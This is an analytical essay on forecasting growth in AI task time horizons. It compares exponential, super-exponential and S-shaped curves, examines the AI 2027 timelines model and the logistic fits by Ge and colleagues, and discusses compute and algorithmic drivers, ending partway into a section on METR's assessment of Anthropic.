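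Data from the first year would hardly help a forecaster choose between the curves. Tenfold growth fits a constant doubling time of 3.5 months equally well. That exponential curve matches the shrinking-doubling curve at the start and end of the year and never differs from it by more than 11% in between. Measurement uncertainty can be far larger than that, as METR's 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned a factor of 12.5. But two years after the first year ends, the shrinking-doubling curve is more than 3,000 times higher than the exponential.

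The size of the reduction is just as hard to see early on. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, growth in the first year would be 9.8-fold instead of 10.4-fold. After three years, it would be about 39,000-fold instead of 3.8 million-fold.

A growth rate can keep rising without leading to infinity. Suppose the pace starts at three doublings a year and rises steadily by about 0.8 each year. Growth in the first year is again about tenfold, but after three years it is about 5,700-fold, and it stays finite on every date. "Super-exponential" therefore describes only which way a curve bends, and forecasters also need to know the specific curve.

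### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025.

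Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 40%, 50% and 10%. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, ending in December 2028. If the first takes 2.5 months, the end date is April 2027, and if it takes 9 months, September 2032.

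Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years on METR's kind of task, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland's threshold is about 16 doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes, which would take 73 months if the doubling time stayed constant and 37 if it shrank. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold would take 45 months or 29, respectively. These calculations leave out the forecast's other adjustments, including AI speeding up its own development, which makes growth faster than exponential even in the constant-doubling version.

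In May 2025 Lifland revised the model so that doubling times became more likely to shrink as horizons grew, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by five months. The original model had fixed the reduction at 10%, and allowing for uncertainty about that figure added only one month. The effect is small partly because changing the curve shifts forecast dates much less than forecast capability levels.

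A physicist who writes under the name titotal found that the curve's limit, T/(1 − r), doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the model would reach infinity on the same date from 15 nanoseconds as from 15 minutes. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the pace of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is.

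The hyperbolic equation supports this reply, because a lower y₀ makes t* later if k stays fixed. On AI 2027's curve, starting from 15 nanoseconds would make the first doubling take about 16 years and put the limit about 163 years away. The odd result arises only because the forecaster sets T directly and can forget that it applies to a particular horizon.

The reply also explains that the curve's underlying variable is effective compute, not time. Each doubling of the horizon takes fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. If growth in effective compute slowed enough, doublings could still take longer in calendar time.

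### Why longer tasks might get easier to add

The researchers who introduced time horizons gave one reason to expect a rising rate. Suppose an AI can do every task that human experts can, at any length, with at least an 80% chance of success. Its 80% time horizon is infinite, because its success rate never drops below 80%. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, time horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

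This argument about how the trend ends doesn't establish when it starts to bend upward. Horizons could follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart for another ten doublings and then become infinite with a single new model. Lifland, who wrote this part of the *Response to titotal's critique*, accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely. Based on experience with coding projects, Lifland expects the bend to become substantial when horizons reach weeks to months.

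A second argument is that doubling the length of tasks an AI can do may require fewer new skills as the tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Someone doing a months-long project has to divide it into parts, attempt each part, notice mistakes and revise the plan. A longer project uses these same skills more often, so an AI that has learned them for a three-month project may need to learn little more for a six-month one.

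In AI 2027's curve, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. A working month is 20 working days, or about 4.3 doublings longer than a day, so going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes 63% as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic based this speedup on how difficulty seems to grow for people, and they doubted whether the pattern would transfer to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. If AI needs extensive training on tasks of each new length, doublings could even get slower, because long tasks take longer to attempt and good examples of them are probably scarcer.

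Some evidence from 2026 supports the skills argument, at least for work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems using only moderately sophisticated scaffolding to complete software projects that would take people months or years. One was a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. An AI that can test each part of a project before moving on can keep errors from accumulating. These examples are weaker evidence about long projects whose parts are hard to check, and because they were selected, they don't show how often AI systems succeed.

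### Objections to an infinite horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic themselves objected to the first argument in a 2025 footnote. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, even for an AI that beats every human at every length. People's success rates also fall with task length, and the people who attempted METR's tasks had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by its method, although METR thought this was artificially low because its payment scheme encouraged them to give up early.

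By the end of the year, Lifland had come to think that a superintelligent coder would more likely than not have an infinite horizon. The horizon would be finite only if the coder's success rate eventually fell below 80% as tasks got longer. It would be infinite if the rate rose with task length, or if it fell but leveled off above 80%. Under Lifland's definition, the AI gets more time and computing power for longer tasks, which makes both of these outcomes more plausible.

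To see how this could work, suppose a human programmer is sped up 100-fold, can make 100 independent attempts in the time normally allowed for one, and can recognise a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which exceeds 80% once p is above about 1.6%. This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the programmer fails because of a missing skill, all 100 attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

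A more basic objection is that the infinity comes from measuring difficulty in human time. The AI Futures Project largely agrees. It expects the growth rate of time horizons to rise because METR defines them relative to people, but doesn't expect this of every measure. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

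Suppose AI ability rises by the same amount every year and passes the level at which AI can do every task that people can, however long the task takes them. METR's time horizon would rise to infinity as AI approached that level, even though ability was still rising at the same rate. Some problems would still be too hard for the AI, but people couldn't solve them either, so METR's scale couldn't include them because it relies on human completion times.

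The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to relate the two measures would then fail, because it gives a finite horizon for every finite score. None of the models they used was near the point where the formula would fail.

One could instead define a task's length by its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it takes. An infinite horizon would then mean that an AI could do tasks of unlimited difficulty, which no AI could do. The AI Futures Project sees the appeal of this definition but knows of no precise version. A horizon measured relative to people is more useful for judging when AI can replace human labour. But a vertical line on a chart of that horizon would mean that AI had passed people, which would not by itself show that its abilities had grown explosively.

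### What the data can tell apart

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. This is good evidence against a strong bend over those six years but weak evidence against a mild one, because a hyperbolic curve turns into an exponential as ε approaches zero, and AI 2027's ε is only about 0.15.

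Extending AI 2027's curve backwards shows how hard it is to rule out a slowly rising growth rate. METR estimates that GPT-3, released in 2020, had an 80% time horizon of about 2 seconds. Projecting back from 15 minutes in March 2025 gives about 4 seconds with AI 2027's shrinking doubling times and about 3 seconds with a constant doubling time of 7 months, both close to METR's estimate. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about a tenth of a second, so that rate could only describe a recent, faster period. The AI Futures Project puts little weight on such early models because METR measured them with very short tasks unlike the rest of its suite.

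titotal made the same point by fitting two upward-bending curves to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project accepted this criticism. It said that it relied mainly on the conceptual arguments, and that the recent acceleration was only weak evidence for its curve.

That acceleration could also be a single jump. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up in 2024 both in METR's time horizons and on Epoch's own capabilities index. The AI Futures Project expected that measuring in human task times would by itself make the growth rate of time horizons rise, but not that of the index. A speed-up on both therefore suggests a common cause, such as new training methods or greater investment. If that cause raised the growth rate only once, growth is again exponential at a faster rate, and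 fitting a curve with a steadily rising growth rate to data from before and after the jump would wrongly project further acceleration.

The period since then is the better test. Redwood Research estimates that the doubling time was roughly 3.5 months during 2025, followed by a big but unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026. METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months. If these estimates are accurate, the doubling time has hardly changed since 2025, as one would expect after a single jump.

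But the doubling time on AI 2027's curve also averages 3.6 months between March 2025 and November 2026, before accounting for AI speeding up research. It falls from 4.5 months to 2.5 over that period, so the average alone can't distinguish the curve from a constant rate. The next year should be much more informative, because time horizons would grow about 10-fold at a constant doubling time of 3.6 months and about 74-fold on AI 2027's curve. A gap that large should be detectable even with METR's wide error margins, provided its tasks are long enough to measure those time horizons.

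*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes to detect a rising growth rate by checking for a positive third derivative, which means that the acceleration of a capability is increasing. But exponential growth at a constant rate also meets this condition, since the third derivative of y₀e^(gt) is g³y, which is always positive. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative isn't enough to show that doubling times are shrinking. A more direct test is whether the second derivative of the capability's logarithm is positive, since it is zero for exponential growth.

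Orban tested a detector for rising third derivatives only on simulated data. Between the low-noise and high-noise tests, its detection rate fell from 95% to 85% and its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 15%. If one series in ten had a rising third derivative, the detector would produce more false alarms than correct detections at the high noise level. Detection is harder still with real AI data, because METR's trend rests on a small number of frontier models and taking each derivative magnifies the noise.

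### How much the choice of curve matters

Since the data don't settle the shape of the growth curve, forecasters have to choose it largely by judgement. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced AI 2027's model in December, now assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, with a median reduction of 8%, but lets users choose constant or lengthening doublings. It also says that the original 45% chance given to shrinking doublings should have been higher.

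In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project listed this choice among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. It said people strongly disagree about how far the trend bends upward, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". It now gives most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version of its uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

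Forecasts using the new measure depend less on the shape of the growth curve because the target is fewer doublings away. One of the project's forecasters estimates that uplift is 2 today and that AI could replace all of a company's programmers once uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. This takes 21 months if every doubling takes five months, and 18 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same choice of curve changed the wait by three years for Lifland's 10-year time horizon, which was 16 doublings away in 2025. However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, and estimates of its current value rely partly on surveys of AI companies' own staff.

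## Whether a coming slowdown can be seen in the data

A growth rate must eventually fall. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves) an annoying but technically true talking point. Knowing this isn't enough to predict when the curve will flatten or how high it will get first. Past data usually can't show this either, for a mathematical reason.

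### The logistic equation

The standard S-shaped curve comes from adding one term to the equation for exponential growth:

dy/dt = gy(1 − y/K)

Here K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. The proportional growth rate is g(1 − y/K), so it falls as y rises. At 1% of the ceiling, y still grows at 99% of the full rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of the full rate, and at half the ceiling, at 50%. The solution is

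y = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the inflection point, the date on which y reaches K/2. Until then y gains more each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains less.

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the solution is approximately

y ≈ Ke^(−gt₀) × e^(gt)

The early part of a logistic curve is approximately exponential, so it looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. From early data, forecasters can estimate the line's slope, g, and its height, which is set by Ke^(−gt₀), but they can't estimate the ceiling K and the inflection time t₀ separately. For example, if a quantity doubles every four months, a ceiling 100 times higher with an inflection 27 months later gives nearly the same early line.

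The table shows two time horizons that both start at one hour and at first double about every four months. One has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 18.6 | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 39 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 65 | 178 | 2.8 |
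| 3 | 84 | 487 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 98 | 2,906 | 30 |

The lower curve reaches its inflection point after 2.2 years. Eight months earlier, the two curves differ by about 20%, and even at the inflection point they differ by a factor of two. Measurement noise can easily hide a gap of that size. For Claude Opus 4.5, *how to game the metr plot* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11.

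A slowdown is easier to see in the growth rate than in the level, because by the inflection the doubling time has already gone from four months to eight. But the growth rate is uncertain too. METR's interval for the recent doubling time extends about a fifth either side of the estimate. If a forecaster can establish that growth has slowed by no more than a fifth, then y/K is at most 0.2, and the ceiling is at least five times the current level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, fivefold growth takes a little over eight months, so even this fairly clean record would rule out only a fairly close ceiling.

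*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in METR's actual results. It fitted four curves to the growth of AI ability: one that gives exponential growth in time horizons, one that accelerates, one that can bend either way, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the accelerating curve in November 2027, while the one that levels off almost never reached it. The flexible curve bent upward, so the data showed no sign of a slowdown, but they couldn't rule one out.

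### An inflection dated to June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

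The paper's stated aim was to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own, and it accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so we can estimate the ceiling their curve implies by doubling its value there. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's August 2025 estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve's mean squared error of 27 suggests that it typically missed a model's horizon by about five minutes, so its value at the inflection in early June was probably close to those two estimates. The implied ceiling is therefore roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

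There was some reason to see a slowdown in the data at the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.5 times that of o3, released less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of about 200 days, compared with METR's estimate of 109 days on the same task suite for models since 2024.

### Fitting hours or logarithms

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves. Both methods minimise squared errors, but they weight the AI models very differently.

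If a curve misses GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10%, the error is about 14 minutes, or 188 when squared. If it doubles GPT-4's horizon from 4 minutes to 8, the squared error is only 16. If it makes GPT-2's two-second horizon ten times too long, the squared error is 0.09. A curve fitted to raw minutes can therefore get the first several years badly wrong while adding very little to its total squared error. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is double the correct value counts equally for every model. That seems better here, since the uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly proportional to their size.

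In practice, the fitted S-curve depends mostly on the models released since o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues point out that the horizons rose in a nearly straight line on a linear scale over those 14 months. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection, so a fit to nearly straight data tends to put the inflection inside the period. The fitted inflection in June 2025 is seven weeks after the period's midpoint.

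Using raw hours gives recent models the most influence, so only a handful of data points largely determine three parameters, including the ceiling. One could defend this by arguing that recent models matter most for a forecast.

By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. They caution that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's line wasn't meant to minimise errors in minutes. Their own more complicated exponential model, with separate terms for basic ability and reasoning, had an error of 2,875. METR's exponential is practically a special case of that model, with the reasoning term set to almost nothing. A model can't do worse than its own special case if both are fitted in the same way, so most of the difference between 2,875 and 340 must come from the fitting method.

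Ge and colleagues also tested every curve on the same models they had used to fit it, a limitation they acknowledge and attribute to the small amount of data. An in-sample test measures how closely a curve matches the existing points, which is weak evidence of how well it predicts later ones.

METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence that growth in time horizons is slowing, and because fitting only the left side of an S-curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data. For example, Ge and colleagues say that METR's S-curve fit put the inflection far in the future, while theirs put it in the past.

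METR's second reason is stronger than its first, but it also makes the first less reassuring. If a ceiling can't be located from the data, a good exponential fit doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

### What the next models did

When Ge and colleagues posted their paper, METR's chart already included a model above the implied ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 nearly seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, with an estimated horizon of almost five hours. The estimate wasn't decisive evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval extended below two hours.

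Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Drawing on The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

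METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 4.6 to 5.7 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is still twice that, and it remains above the adjusted ceiling, at 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR removes public tasks. A 40-hour working week is at least seven times the adjusted ceiling.

The forecast that dated the inflection was therefore wrong. METR's original seven-month doubling trend was also too slow, though by less. Extended from GPT-5, it would have given a time horizon of about 11 hours by late November 2026, or 17 hours with the same adjustment for the new task suite.

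### Exponential growth from a series of S-curves

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which is more interesting because it proposes a cause. It splits a model's time horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Here b is base ability, which comes from things like model size and training data, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model considerably more useful.

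Each part follows its own S-curve. Base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out. Reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the single curve's inflection point. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising.

This version stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives roughly 7 hours for that month, or 10 hours on the new suite. Opus 4.6 had already passed both figures in February, so the predicted level was clearly too low. The predicted date of the bend is harder to reject, because METR's November results came only five months after it.

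Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about technologies whose capability is the product of several S-curves. They take k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points and multiply them. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially at rate k. After the last, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, if x is time and α is the spacing of the inflections, the product is roughly

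exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

They describe this middle phase as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base. Differentiating the logarithm gives a proportional growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. With four curves, the rate starts at 4 and drops by about 1 as each curve flattens, so the doubling time has doubled by the time two have flattened. A forecaster could see that slowdown coming, but METR's doubling times have become shorter.

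The theorem produces a gradual slowdown because all the curves grow at full speed from the beginning and nothing replaces the ones that flatten. In the formula for reasoning, by contrast, the factor 1 + γ₂r stays at 1 until reasoning arrives, then climbs to a new level and stays there. Suppose researchers find a new method of this kind every year, and each raises the time horizon tenfold over about a year before it is exhausted. Horizons then grow tenfold a year on average, although every method levels off. If researchers find five such methods and no sixth, growth stops about a year after the fifth arrives, but the data from the first four years are the same as they would be if a sixth were coming.

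This part of the argument still holds even though the predicted date was wrong. An exponential trend may depend on a supply of new methods, and the trend itself doesn't show how many are left. Ge and colleagues say that this can be judged only from domain knowledge. The timing of the 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI found mainly in programming and mathematics, is consistent with one new method having produced much of the recent growth.

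The advances that sustain growth may not have to be breakthroughs. Growth since February could mean that reasoning had much more room to improve than the fitted curve allowed, or that other methods took over, and we can't tell which from time horizons alone. If progress comes from hundreds of small improvements to data, training and software, it doesn't depend on any one of them, and a year without a breakthrough might barely be visible in the data. Ge and colleagues accept that their two parts could be divided further, but think too little information about leading models is public to do so.

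### What gave warning in earlier technologies

Aircraft speed records came from several technologies, some of which levelled off. In April 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, and no piston-engined aircraft officially beat that for 30 years. Engineers knew that propellers limited speed, because drag rises sharply as the blade tips approach the speed of sound and the propeller becomes much less efficient. Jet engines avoided that limit, and a jet set a record of 975 km/h in November 1945.

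The official speed record for jet aircraft reached about 3,530 km/h in 1976 and has stayed there. Heating makes faster flight difficult, and there has been little demand for a crewed jet that could beat the record. Propeller aircraft speeds had also levelled off before jets replaced them. A chart of speeds could show each plateau only after it had begun, and it couldn't show that a replacement would end the first but not the second. Knowledge of propellers, jet engines and the market for fast aircraft was more useful for predicting both.

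The slowdown in processor clock speeds was easier to see coming. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 1 gigahertz in March 2000 to just over 3 in November 2002, doubling about every 20 months. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since.

Heat limited the growth of processor clock speeds. For decades, smaller transistors had run at lower voltages, which kept the power used per square centimetre under control. Voltages then stopped falling fast enough, partly because very small transistors leak current. Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned in 2001 that, on existing trends, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Clock speeds were still rising quickly at the time, so extrapolating from them would have missed a problem that was already visible in the power figures.

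A comparable warning for AI would come from whatever is driving the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, the January post that put growth at ten times a year, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. A company can multiply a small part of its budget many times over, but it can't keep doing so once that part is most of the total. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was almost the same as the post's, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. Companies' spending on reinforcement learning could show whether the slowdown is getting closer before the time horizons do.

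## What drives the growth rate and whether it can last

Forecasters can also start from the causes of a trend. METR's time horizons have grown because AI companies bought more computing power, found better training methods and hired more researchers. The trend should continue as long as those inputs keep growing at the same rates and capabilities keep responding to them in the same way. If growth in one input is about to slow, a forecaster can lower the forecast before the slowdown appears in measured capabilities.

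### How fast the inputs are growing

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to a December 2026 summary of Epoch AI's data by Our World in Data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so the growth rate for the last year or two is less certain.

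Compute spending has grown at a similar pace. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Revenue helps pay for this, and its growth has sped up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before.

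The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' spending. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). There is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Total capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but that average includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow towards the same rate.

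A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. If its computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share rises 1.6-fold a year, and a company that starts with a tenth of the total would need all of it in about five years. Epoch AI thinks the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total chip production. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $8 trillion in three years, roughly a quarter of current annual US economic output.

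Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that it grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some published estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also says that most of the progress may come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If so, efficiency partly depends on compute, and would grow more slowly if compute did.

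| Input | Growth factor per year | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4.3 | Budgets and chip supply |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | Revenue and investors' willingness to pay |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | Revenue and investors' willingness to pay |
| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 | Slower growth in chip sales |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | Investment already near $1 trillion a year |
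| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3.5, very uncertain | Harder-to-find ideas and limited compute for experiments |

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

To turn growth in compute into a forecast of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues use two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. AC is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever function converts it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

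dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. λ and β are positive constants. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. Efficiency growth therefore slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when A^β grows more slowly. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, where the extra experiments just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of this adjustment takes only months because compute is growing so quickly.

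From the first equation, the growth rate of the time horizon is

ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, this becomes

horizon growth rate = ε(1 + λ/β)g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so the model implies that ε was constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so if compute growth halved, horizon growth would too.

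Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ε(1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. If compute grew fourfold a year, time horizons would grow about 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If compute grew only twofold a year, time horizons would double every 13.6 months.

The researchers tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with similar slopes in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. At that slope, ten times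 as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Most of those horizons were converted from benchmark scores, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The test also covers only the effect of training compute, so it can't confirm the equation for algorithmic progress.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80% success, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress would come after the slowdown begins. The delays are longer if extra compute helps less at larger scales. In a version of the model that allows for this, AI reaches one-week tasks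 seven years late instead of two.

The recent tenfold yearly growth in time horizons doesn't fit these numbers. With the same constants, it would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year, but training compute has grown only about 4.3-fold. Steady growth in compute therefore can't explain why time horizons began growing faster, though slower compute growth could still slow them, as the model predicts. AI models can already do some tasks that take a person a working week. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around the middle of 2027.

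The model also assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. AI that did the work of a million researchers would make no difference in the second equation, because labour doesn't appear in it. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more compute. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had been growing, so it doesn't cover AI suddenly multiplying the available labour.

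### A temporary boost from new training methods

One explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that companies found a new use for compute and scaled it up quickly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. On the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so estimates of the new growth rate are still imprecise.

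Epoch AI can't separate the causes of growth in AI capabilities because, within the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computation while a model is answering, and models that write out their reasoning. The first two can raise the growth rate only as long as companies keep scaling them up faster than their total compute.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning uses 1% of it. If the company also increases that share tenfold each year, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year. After two years the share reaches 100%, and compute for reinforcement learning can then grow no faster than the total.

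Run-time computation has a less definite limit. A company can let a model work on a problem for ten times as long if it has the chips and a customer willing to pay. There is still room for growth. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

A temporary speedup leaves time horizons permanently longer than the old trend would have made them. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, they are more than nine times as long as they would have been with a doubling time of seven months. If growth then returned to the old rate, a forecast that extended the old trend from 2024 would stay almost two years behind, and one that extended the faster trend would be far too high.

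Growth after reinforcement learning's share of compute levels off would best show whether its boost was temporary. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, it probably was. If they kept doubling every three or four months, something else must be sustaining the pace. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Testers could also give old and new models the same amount of run-time computation per task. Any improvement that disappeared would have come from using more computation on each answer.

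### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's own contribution to AI research may also drive the growth rate, and it could keep growing as the models improve. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews with staff, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

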